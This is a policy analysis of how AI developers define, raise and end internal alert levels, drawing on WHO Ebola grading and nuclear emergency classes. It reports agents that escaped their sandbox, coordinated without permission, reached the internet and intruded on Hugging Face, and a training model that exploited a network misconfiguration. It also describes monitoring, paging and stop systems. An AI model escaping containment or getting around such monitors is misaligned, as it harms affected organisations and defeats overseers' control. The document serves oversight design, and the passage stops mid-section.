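# Internal alert levels at AI developers: how they are raised, lowered and checked without a public announcement

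## What an internal alert level is

An internal alert level is a graded state of readiness that an organisation declares to its staff without announcing it publicly. Each level carries set duties. Armed forces, hospitals and nuclear operators have long used such scales, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have recently begun to write similar rules. At a raised level, a developer might put more people on call, stop a training run, or block most of its engineers from using a model, and its customers might not notice any change.

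The subject became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release, so a safety rule that takes effect only at a product launch would not have applied to it. One OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

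Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had pointed to the gap a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expected AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps never releasing some of them, and found almost no governance of this internal use.

### The four parts

A scheme needs four things before it counts as an internal alert level:

- a trigger, meaning an observation that, by written rule, requires someone to raise the level or at least to consider raising it;
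- a named state, which staff in different offices understand in the same way and which sits on a scale with at least one other step;
- duties that follow from the state, including who acts, by when, and with what money or authority;
- a rule for ending it, either exit criteria (conditions, written in advance, that must hold before anyone lowers the level) or an expiry date on which the level lapses unless someone renews it and gives reasons.

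All four involve what OpenAI and others call decision rights, which are written rules for who may raise a level, pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. A scale without them can look complete on paper, but it fails when two managers each assume the other has the authority.

Public health has a well-documented example. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, grades emergencies for internal purposes. The 2013 version of its *Emergency Response Framework* was in force when Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014.

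For a sudden event such as an earthquake or a chemical spill, the first report triggered a risk assessment with a 48-hour limit, and WHO had to make a grading decision within 24 hours of the result. Droughts, long wars and slowly building outbreaks have no clear starting point, so WHO listed looser prompts for them, including new health data, a change in scale, newspaper headlines and another agency's decision to grade. It allowed five days for grading these events.

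WHO used four states, "ungraded" and Grades 1, 2 and 3. It defined the grades largely by the size of the response, which was minimal for Grade 1, moderate for Grade 2 and substantial for Grade 3. The head of a country office and the regional office could agree on a Grade 1 together. Anything that might be a Grade 2 or 3 went to a teleconference of the Global Emergency Management Team, which included directors from the regional offices and headquarters.

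Duties began as soon as that call ended. WHO had to name a contact point and reassign its country office staff within 12 hours, and an experienced team had to arrive in the country within 72 hours. A Grade 1 response used whatever money the country office had, while regional funds were available for Grade 2 and global funds for Grade 3. At Grade 3, WHO sent extra staff on a "no-regrets" basis, without waiting for proof that they were needed. The Regional Director (for a Grade 2) or the Director-General (for a Grade 3) had to e-mail the whole organisation within 24 hours.

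Managers removed the grade when they judged the acute phase to be over, which WHO generally expected within three months, and sent another e-mail to say so. Later rules leave less to judgement. Under WHO's *Assessment and Grading*, a part of its staff manual that dates from 2023, managers review a grade every three months and remove it after six, unless WHO extends it for a set period or the wider humanitarian system keeps its own top level in force.

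The manual's approach to timing is also relevant to AI developers. A WHO country office reassigns staff and starts work as soon as the first analysis shows a need, without waiting for a grade. The grade, which follows within a day, brings in the rest of the organisation and gives access to larger sums (more than US$50,000 from the contingency fund).

### Two scales in one outbreak

A Public Health Emergency of International Concern, unlike an internal grade, is addressed to the whole world. WHO's Director-General declares it under the International Health Regulations, which bind all of WHO's member states, after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The declaration comes with temporary recommendations to governments, but WHO does not control how countries respond. After the Ebola declaration, more than 40 countries imposed travel and trade measures beyond anything WHO had recommended,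 according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), the outside experts who reviewed WHO's response. An internal grade applies to WHO's own staff and budget, and WHO can assign one without consulting governments.

In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO used both a grade and a public declaration. Guinea's health ministry reported the outbreak on 23 March. The journal article *The Political Economy of the Ebola Virus Disease (EVD)* recounts that WHO first gave it a Grade 2 and later raised it to Grade 3, partly because an infected traveller had carried the virus to Nigeria. WHO made the public declaration on 8 August, and the Director-General ended it on 29 March 2016, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*.

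The date of the Grade 3 decision is harder to establish. The outside experts' first report, WHO's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), mentions the decision but doesn't date it. A Senegalese case report, *Experience on the management of the first imported Ebola virus disease case*, says the virus reached Nigeria on 20 July. If its arrival there helped prompt the regrading, WHO moved to Grade 3, its top internal grade, no earlier than that day and so at most 19 days before the public declaration.

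The gap was much longer when counted from the first internal grade, Grade 2. The journal article doesn't give the day of that decision either, but places it before an entry for 25 April, so WHO staff would have worked under a raised level for more than three months before there was a formal declaration. WHO did speak publicly during that time, describing an "unprecedented outbreak" at a press conference in April. An organisation can discuss a problem in public without announcing its internal level of readiness.

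So the two scales moved separately, as WHO had designed them to, but the separation may not have done much good. The first report found that both the Grade 3 and the declaration had come late. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel went further in its final report and blamed the late use of WHO's emergency procedures on the judgements about whether to declare. If that is right, the use of those internal procedures depended on the public decision, and an internal level loses most of its value when it has to wait for a public one.

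Some of the causes of delay that the experts listed apply only to a public declaration. WHO's leaders worried about challenging governments and damaging trade, and they remembered the criticism that followed their 2009 influenza pandemic declaration. These are not reasons to withhold a grade from an organisation's own staff. Other causes would slow any scale, public or internal. Data were poor, and warnings from experienced field staff either never reached senior leaders or made no impression on them. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) adds another cause of this second kind, officials' failure to recognise the threat. Drawing on internal WHO documents and interviews, it argues that by 2014 health officials had come to see Ebola as a neglected tropical disease and no longer as a model case of a dangerous emerging infection, so the systems for ranking threats gave it low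 priority.

The experts also objected that a public declaration is a single yes-or-no decision. They asked the committee that was to review the International Health Regulations' role in the outbreak to consider an intermediate level, which would alert other countries sooner. WHO's internal scale already had several grades, but the experts found that these grades, the levels of the wider humanitarian system and the Regulations were not well coordinated.

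### Severity and capability

An alert level is different from a severity level, which rates how bad one incident is, though people often confuse them. WHO guards against this confusion in its 2024 personnel rules, under which a grade indicates the response that WHO must mount for an event, "not its assessed level of risk". A serious outbreak in a country with strong hospitals may need little from WHO, while a smaller one where the health system has collapsed may need a great deal. For this reason, WHO instructed managers in its 2013 criteria to weigh the capacity of national authorities as well as the scale of the event.

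A severity rating can still trigger a change in readiness. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a framework, under development in August 2026, that will define which model behaviours require escalation and how to respond to each degree of severity. The rating measures how serious the behaviour is, and a separate rule uses it to determine the company's state of readiness.

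A capability threshold has less in common with an alert level. It is a level of model ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are due. Developers publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their policies on severe risks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A threshold concerns what a model can do, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws has that ability whether or not anything is wrong. The company can raise its own alert level on Sunday and lower it on Wednesday without any change in the model.

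### Who may know

Without making a public announcement, a developer can still inform at least four groups between the engineer who first sees a problem and the general public. The Hugging Face incident and the Ebola outbreak give examples for each. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, its board's safety committee was overseeing the review. The company later added that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the models had behaved.

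| Circle | Example |
|---|---|
| The team | In late May 2026 one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| The company | WHO's Director-General had to e-mail all staff within 24 hours of a Grade 3 |
| The board | The Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident |
| Affected parties | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, a day before it told the public |
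| Regulators and outside evaluators | METR and Redwood Research were at work by 29 July 2026, four weeks before OpenAI published its full findings |
| The public | The Ebola declaration of 8 August 2014; OpenAI's statement of 21 July 2026 |

"Short of public disclosure" covers every row except the last. A company could tell its board, a victim and a government agency without making a public announcement, which is very different from only one team knowing. The word "disclosure" therefore means little unless the writer says who was told.

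The circles need not widen in the order of the table. A company whose agents are inside another organization's servers has reason to call that organization before it convenes the board. Some rules skip circles by design. The WHO Director-General must notify the UN Secretary-General and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator of an internal WHO Grade 3 under *Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation for Infectious Disease Events*, a protocol of the IASC, the committee that coordinates UN and other humanitarian agencies. Stix and colleagues propose something similar for AI, which they call targeted transparency. Before using a highly advanced system internally, a developer would share information about the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

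Since 2014, WHO has begun publishing its current grades on its website, as its personnel rules note, though it still calls grading an internal procedure. Strictly speaking, those grades are no longer unannounced, but they work as before because the duties they create fall on WHO's staff. An alert level is internal if it governs the conduct of the body that sets it, even if that body publishes it.

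### Four cases

A single page, meaning an urgent automatic call to staff on duty at any hour, is not an alert level. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has connected such calls to its chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. For the most severe alerts, staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false are expected to pause the activity. This process has a trigger, a duty and a kind of ending, but no named state. Other teams remain under the same rules as before, and if the alarm proves false, the company never left its ordinary level. A written rule could make pages a trigger for an alert level, for instance by requiring a raised level after a second confirmed page in a week.

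A company-wide pause of one model comes much closer to being an alert level. Everyone who works with the model knows that its state has changed and what they must now not do, and "running" and "paused" form a two-level scale. The pause qualifies as an alert level when it is based on a written trigger and staff know what must be true before work resumes. If an executive orders people to stop and nobody records why or until when, the company has taken a safety measure without setting an alert level. The measure may be sensible, but staff cannot use it to predict the next one.

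A published capability rating is not an internal alert level, because it is public and describes a model rather than the company. A rating may well bring duties with it. OpenAI, for example, now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models of its Astra class, which it says may have critical cyber capabilities, run with access to tools. But these duties are standing safeguards that apply for as long as anyone runs the model, so there is no raised state from which the company later returns to normal. A rating could also trigger an alert level, if a developer wrote a rule putting its security team on higher readiness for the month after a model first tests above some threshold.

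The closest thing to an internal alert level is an executive memo declaring a commercial emergency, such as OpenAI's "code red" over competition for ChatGPT. Such a memo can use a colour as its name, reach the whole staff and move people off their projects within the day. It doesn't qualify because the executive declares the emergency based on their own reading of the market and decides when it ends. A company could fix both problems by writing down, for example, what loss of users triggers the alert and on what date it expires. It would then have a full internal alert level, used to protect revenue.

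## What AI developers have published about their own levels

No major AI developer appears to have published a complete description of an internal alert level, with a trigger, a named state, duties and a rule for ending it. OpenAI has published the most about duties, and Google DeepMind has long had a written trigger.

Most of what developers publish is about models and their capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that recur across companies. They include conditions for halting deployment or development if a dangerous capability emerges before its safeguards are ready, a timetable for testing, and some form of internal and external oversight. A developer could keep all of these commitments without having decided who responds if an agent leaves its test environment in the middle of the night.

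### OpenAI's response plan

OpenAI handles such events under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, it summarised the plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow the plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident, work out its cause, scope and impact, and may hold a retrospective afterwards. OpenAI also checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities and whether it should contact anyone else.

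OpenAI was rating the severity of incidents before July, but its summary doesn't list the severity levels, the criteria for them, or how fast staff must act at each one. The numbered tiers in the same document are capability thresholds, not severity levels. For example, a model reaches Tier 3 for cyber offence if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

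OpenAI also keeps a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. An agent that breaks into another company's servers could fall under either plan, since the event is both a failure of model behaviour and an intrusion. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that what agents do doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this behaviour can take specialists from several teams. Having two plans creates some risk that staff will treat such an incident as an ordinary security problem and never ask why the model acted as it did.

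### The paging rule

The most specific duty that OpenAI has published concerns chain-of-thought monitoring. The company described the rule on 18 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and again in the technical report. It works as follows:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events.
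2. If the system surfaces something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
3. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They may end the experiment at once.
4. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

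The fourth step matters most because it shifts the burden of proof. Somebody has to argue for stopping during the first half hour, but after that the people who want to continue must be able to show that nothing is wrong. A research team under pressure to finish a run will usually find it easier to say "we're still looking into it" than "we're sure it's fine", and under this rule the first answer leads to a pause.

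The rule has some weaknesses. Notifying staff within 30 minutes is a goal, and the time is measured from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be some time after the activity begins. If a severe alert took the full half hour to reach staff and they then used their full half hour to investigate, an agent could keep working for an hour after detection. OpenAI writes that teams are "expected" to pause, but in its August descriptions it didn't specify whose decision stands if the security team wants to stop and the research team doesn't, or what happens when nobody answers the page. In August OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

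OpenAI requires this monitoring only when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident) uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluations. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The company says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, which might make a developer hesitate to monitor everything.

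Earlier coverage was narrower, though OpenAI's two August accounts differ on how narrow. In its 18 August post, the company wrote that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. In the technical report, it described the focus as internal coding "rather than research workloads". On either account, much research activity went unmonitored.

### Evidence that the rule works

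OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

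This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and a replay can show that the page would have gone out but not that the people who received it would have stopped the run.

An incident on 20 September was a better test because nobody had designed the monitoring around it. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today reported that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Both times were well within OpenAI's targets.

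OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The published paging rule covers only the activity that set off the alarm, so OpenAI must have based the wider halt on either another rule or its executives' judgement. With an internal alert level, staff would know in advance when a problem in one run is a reason to stop the others.

### OpenAI's promised misalignment protocol

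In the technical report, OpenAI promised to add a misalignment escalation and response protocol to the existing plan. It has four parts.

The first is the set of severity-based triggers, with a response for each level. OpenAI said the triggers would cover behaviour such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and circumvention of another organisation's security controls.

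The second part is an escalation path, so that a concern reaches the right people whether a monitor or an employee detects it first. In the third, OpenAI would specify which teams must join the response. In the fourth, it would specify who decides on the most consequential steps, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, coordinating notices to affected parties and approving a restart.

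Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI proposed something that looks more like a graded scale for training. It said it would set severity thresholds to decide whether misalignment during reinforcement learning should be contained immediately, corrected while the run continues, or corrected before the next run. A scale like this would help an engineer who sees a model cheating on a task decide how urgently to respond.

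Even if OpenAI delivers all of this, it may not have an internal alert level. The protocol as described would rate incidents and assign responses to them. It would also name who approves a restart, which is part of a rule for ending a pause, but OpenAI's outline has no exit criteria or expiry date. Nor does it include a named state that would change the duties of teams outside the affected project.

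### What OpenAI has delivered since August

OpenAI has made the most visible progress on ways to stop work. In August it was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. By November it had a central system called Control Room, which the Russian-language news outlet The Insider described in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

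Every research job has its own identifier in Control Room. Before the software running a model returns an answer, it requests permission for that job, and the system denies the request if someone has stopped the job. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI says it is working to remove the delay.

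Control Room also depends less on someone answering the page, because the monitoring model can order a stop itself. If the system fails or comes under attack, it blocks all requests until it recovers. In November this safeguard covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

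There has been less progress on the written rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power to show that an activity's risks are acceptable. OpenAI offered initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. The Insider reported that by November, any research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety justification. This is a condition for starting work, which is different from a rule about what to do when work goes wrong.

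OpenAI has apparently not published a list of its internal severity levels since its August promise. In September it released a framework for reporting misalignment to the public, and on 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release.

OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published a revised version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which it said in August it would "evolve". The latest version appears to be the second, from April 2025, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but an event like the Hugging Face intrusion would probably still fall far short of it. A useful severity scale for incidents needs several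 levels below either threshold, and OpenAI hasn't published those levels.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included early warnings since its first version in May 2024. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It runs early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

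The size of that safety margin depends on how often the company tests. In the first version, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its evaluations whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. If capabilities grow faster than expected, a model can pass both the alert threshold and the critical level before the next test, which is too late for a warning.

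When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but it began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards. It published this in the model's documentation.

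This scheme has the clearest trigger of those published. Its duties are vaguer, because staff work out much of the response plan after the alert. That may be reasonable for a capability that develops over months, but it would work poorly for an agent that is already inside someone else's systems. It is also not obvious how the alert level would be lowered, since a model doesn't usually lose an ability it has shown.

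In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. They let the company act earlier, but like the critical levels, they describe the model rather than the company's readiness.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. These levels depend on what a model can do, so they are not internal alert levels. When Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the capability threshold.

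Less noticed parts of the policy contained the commitments closer to readiness. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training if one became necessary. This promise is unusual, and it is practical because a company that can't afford to stop for two months is unlikely to do so, whatever its rules require.

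In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic committed to developing internal procedures for three kinds of emergency: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and a severe jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or other serious vulnerability in a released model. The response to a jailbreak or other vulnerability could include restricting access to the model. Anthropic also promised to run exercises to check that it was ready.

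Exercises are a strength, because staff may discover in a drill, rather than during an incident, that nobody has the authority to stop a run. But Anthropic named the scenarios in its policy without publishing the procedures, so outsiders could not tell what would trigger them or who would be in charge. The scenarios also did not include a model escaping a test environment during development and attacking another organisation, although the procedure for pausing training might have helped somewhat. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these passages are best read as a record of what it promised at the time.

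### Other developers

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 attached internal restrictions to its risk ratings. If Meta rated a model high risk, it would not release the model and would limit access to a core research team. If it rated the model critical, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. These restrictions resemble those of an internal alert level, because employees would notice them at once even if the public never heard of them, although each rating applies to a single model.

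Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same month, used a two-stage test. A quick assessment looks for leading indicators of dangerous capabilities, and if it finds any, a deeper assessment follows. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 was more concerned with events. If the company found that someone was using its systems in a catastrophic event, it would cut off the accounts involved. If leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI would temporarily shut the whole system down until it had a more targeted response. That gives a trigger, a duty and at least a rough condition for ending the shutdown. But the trigger is extreme, and a company that waits for it has no intermediate state in which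 to investigate a smaller warning.

The best-developed public scheme in China is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research laboratory, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. It divides models into three zones using yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. Under the framework, developers deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, strengthen safeguards and control deployment in the yellow zone, and suspend development or deployment in the red zone. The colours make it look more like a classic alert scale than anything the American companies have published, but it is a proposal for developers to adopt, and a company could endorse it without changing what its own staff do.

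### How outsiders have graded the companies

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a study that scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Those on governance included whether the company had defined escalation procedures for incidents.

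The scores were low, from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in use among the twelve. The weakness extended beyond incident response, since one of the most widespread gaps was the lack of a specified capability threshold for pausing development.

A score like this measures what a company has published. A developer would get little credit for a well-rehearsed plan that it keeps confidential. It could also raise its score by publishing a procedure that its engineers haven't read. The study came out before the events of 2026, so the scores don't reflect what OpenAI has built since.

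The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes a broader comparison called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies and asked a panel of independent experts to grade them. It used public documents and surveyed the companies about their practices. The survey can reveal procedures that a company hasn't published, but the answers are self-reported, and the Institute has no power to inspect the incident logs behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C.

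The companies' replies gave little indication of whether their practices were better than what they had documented. Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep developing its safety and governance measures as its models became more capable. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response.

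## How a level is defined: triggers, duties and the right to raise it

A developer setting up an alert scheme should define its triggers first. If staff can't tell whether a trigger has been met, they will wait for a manager to decide, just as they would have without a written rule.

### What counts as a trigger

A trigger can be a capability result, a model's behaviour, a security signal or an event outside the company.

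Capability results arrive slowly, so a developer has time to define the condition for a level as a number. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies last revised in November 2025, includes such a condition for cyber offence. A model meets it if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take the median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of users who want the advanced cyber functions.

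The template also fixes when to test. Staff run quick evaluations at every doubling of effective computing power, and before a new team gets access, the model receives new tools, or the company relies on it for significant internal operations. A threshold has no effect until somebody tests against it, so this schedule matters about as much as the threshold itself. A threshold can also become outdated. The strongest models of 2026 have probably passed the eight-hour mark, and a trigger that every new model sets off can't be used to distinguish one state of readiness from another.

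A model's behaviour can change within minutes and is harder to interpret. An agent that contacts a blocked website may be testing its limits, or it may have followed an outdated link. A trigger therefore works better when it describes what the agent did rather than why. Engineers can check the logs to see whether an agent sent traffic to an unapproved address, but they may disagree about whether it was trying to escape. OpenAI will face this problem when it writes the severity triggers it has promised.

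An alert scheme should raise the level when responders trace a security signal, such as an administrator account that nobody remembers creating, to one of the company's own AI agents. Hundreds of other agents may be working on the same task with the same tools. These signals usually come from tools that companies bought to catch human intruders, so responders who find an agent behind one may be relieved and close the case.

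Outside events are easy to forget, because no internal system reports them. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) lists external reports of misuse and unusual patterns of use among the triggers a developer should write down. A rival's accident might belong on the list too. If one company's agents escape through a flaw in widely used software, every other developer that runs it has a reason to raise its readiness, even if nothing has yet gone wrong on its own systems.

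### Writing triggers that leave little to argue about

American nuclear plants have used written triggers for decades. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes four classes in its *Emergency Classification*, from an unusual event to a general emergency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* shows how a plant would move up through them during a power failure, and the third column below follows that example.

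| Class | Condition of the plant | Trigger in a power failure | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety could be declining | No grid power to essential circuits for over 15 minutes | Operations staff stand ready |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Only one backup source remains | Emergency staff are available; outside authorities get current information |
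| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | The last backup source fails | Response centres fill, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff take their posts |
| General Emergency | Reactor core damage has begun or soon will | Grid and backup power stay off for a prolonged period | Planned protective actions for the public begin |

The entries in the third column are examples of emergency action levels, which are triggers despite their name. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, a draft of the industry's guide to writing them, defines one as an observable threshold, fixed in advance for a particular site, that places the plant in a given class. The NRC has endorsed the Institute's method. An operator who sees the last backup generator fail doesn't have to estimate the chance of a meltdown,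 because engineers did so years earlier when they assigned the condition to a class.

The guide also warns against triggers such as "off-scale high", because an operator may not be able to tell that reading from a broken instrument. An AI developer has the same problem when a monitor stops reporting, and it is more serious because a capable agent might have stopped it. Missing logs should probably be a separate trigger.

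*Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its operators having the relevant readings. It expressly forbids using those minutes as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid declaring. Where a trigger requires a condition to last for some time, as in the first row of the table, that period and the 15 minutes run concurrently. Under the guide, shift managers are to declare as soon as they can see that the condition will outlast its limit.

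The one exception is that a plant need not declare if an operator corrects a fast-moving fault before the shift manager has finished declaring, for instance by starting a pump that failed to start automatically. An AI developer should be wary of copying this exception, because the operator can see that the running pump has restored cooling, while people who block an agent's connection may not know whether it had another.

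Some of the guide's other provisions would transfer well, including one for planned work. If a test on a plant produces a reading that would normally require a declaration, the plant stays in its ordinary state as long as the test goes as planned and the plant remains within its licence. Cyber evaluations need this kind of exemption because agents in them are supposed to attack things. They also need its limits, so a scan that is expected inside the test environment is a trigger anywhere outside it, even if staff fully understand its source.

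Another provision bases the alert level on how many barriers have failed. A reactor has three barriers between its radioactive material and the outside world: the metal cladding of the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. If two have failed and the third is in doubt, the plant declares a General Emergency, even when the estimated radiation dose points to a lower class. A developer could treat the sandbox, the network controls and the credentials that protect its production systems as its three barriers. If two had failed and the third was in doubt, it would move to its top level without waiting to learn whether anyone had been harmed.

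Barrier counting also makes up for a weakness elsewhere in the guide. When several triggers are met at once, the highest one decides the class, so two Alerts still count as one Alert. That seems reasonable for a plant where control room staff see every reading. But at an AI company, three teams might each see one moderate warning sign in the same week, and a scheme that never combines them would leave all three at the lowest level.

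The nuclear emergency classes are a poor precedent for keeping alert levels secret. A plant must be able to notify state and local agencies within 15 minutes of declaring any emergency, and if the danger is urgent, the authorities should be able to start alerting nearby residents about 15 minutes later. In the most urgent cases, at most 45 minutes pass between the first reading and the first siren. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response*, a plant that declares a General Emergency must also recommend protective measures, such as sheltering or evacuation, within 15 minutes. State and local authorities agree to a plant's original triggers and review them every year, and the NRC has to approve them. AI developers can write triggers in the same way without taking on these obligations, but they would then have no outsiders to notice if a trigger was too lenient.

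### How many levels, and when to move up

An alert scale needs enough steps to match the response to the danger. Decision analysts use a simple method, the cost-loss rule, to find the point at which each step becomes worthwhile. People also use it with weather forecasts, for example to decide whether a council should grit its roads.

Let p be the probability that harm comes, B the loss that readiness would avert if it does, and C the cost of readiness, which the company pays either way. The company should raise its level when

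p × B > C, or equivalently p > C / B.

B covers only the loss that readiness would prevent. If an incident would cost $10 million and a team on standby could save $2 million of that, B is $2 million.

With several levels, each has its own cost C_k and averted loss B_k, and the expected net gain from being at level k is pB_k − C_k. Level k is better than level k−1 when pB_k − C_k is greater than pB_(k−1) − C_(k−1). Rearranging this gives the rule for moving up from level k−1 to level k:

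p > (C_k − C_(k−1)) / (B_k − B_(k−1)).

Only the differences count, because the company is already paying for the level it is on.

In this invented example, a developer puts extra people on call at Level 1, restricts a model to a small team at Level 2, and stops every run at Level 3. Costs and losses are in the same unit of money, and the last three columns give the expected net gain compared with working as usual at three probabilities of harm.

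| Level | C | B | Move up to it when p exceeds | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 1/40 = 2.5% | 3 | 11 | 27 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 9/60 = 15% | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 180 | 50/80 = 62.5% | −42 | −6 | 66 |

The developer should be at Level 1 when the chance of harm is 10%, at Level 2 when it is 30%, and should stop everything when it is 70%. Extra people on call are worth having even at 2.5%, so a company waits far too long if it raises its lowest level only when it thinks something is probably wrong.

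Comparing the top level with doing nothing sets its threshold too low, at 60/180, or 33%. A company that used this threshold would stop all its runs at a 40% chance of harm, for a net gain of 12, when level 2 would have gained it 30.

The same arithmetic can show that a scale has too many steps. Suppose Level 2 cost 30 instead of 10. The threshold for entering Level 2 would rise to 48% and the one for Level 3 would fall to 37.5%, so Level 2 would never be the best choice. The developer should delete it and go straight from Level 1 to Level 3 at about 42%. Real schemes vary in how many levels they have. The NRC gives power reactors four classes but fuel-cycle facilities only two, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks a model's cyber risk as either High or Critical.

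B also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If half of the averted loss would fall on outsiders (as some of it did on Hugging Face) and the developer ignores that half, its values of B become 20, 50 and 90, and every threshold doubles. The third becomes 125%, which no probability can reach, so a developer that applied the rule correctly with this wrong B would never stop its runs, even if it were certain that harm was coming.

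### What the rule leaves out

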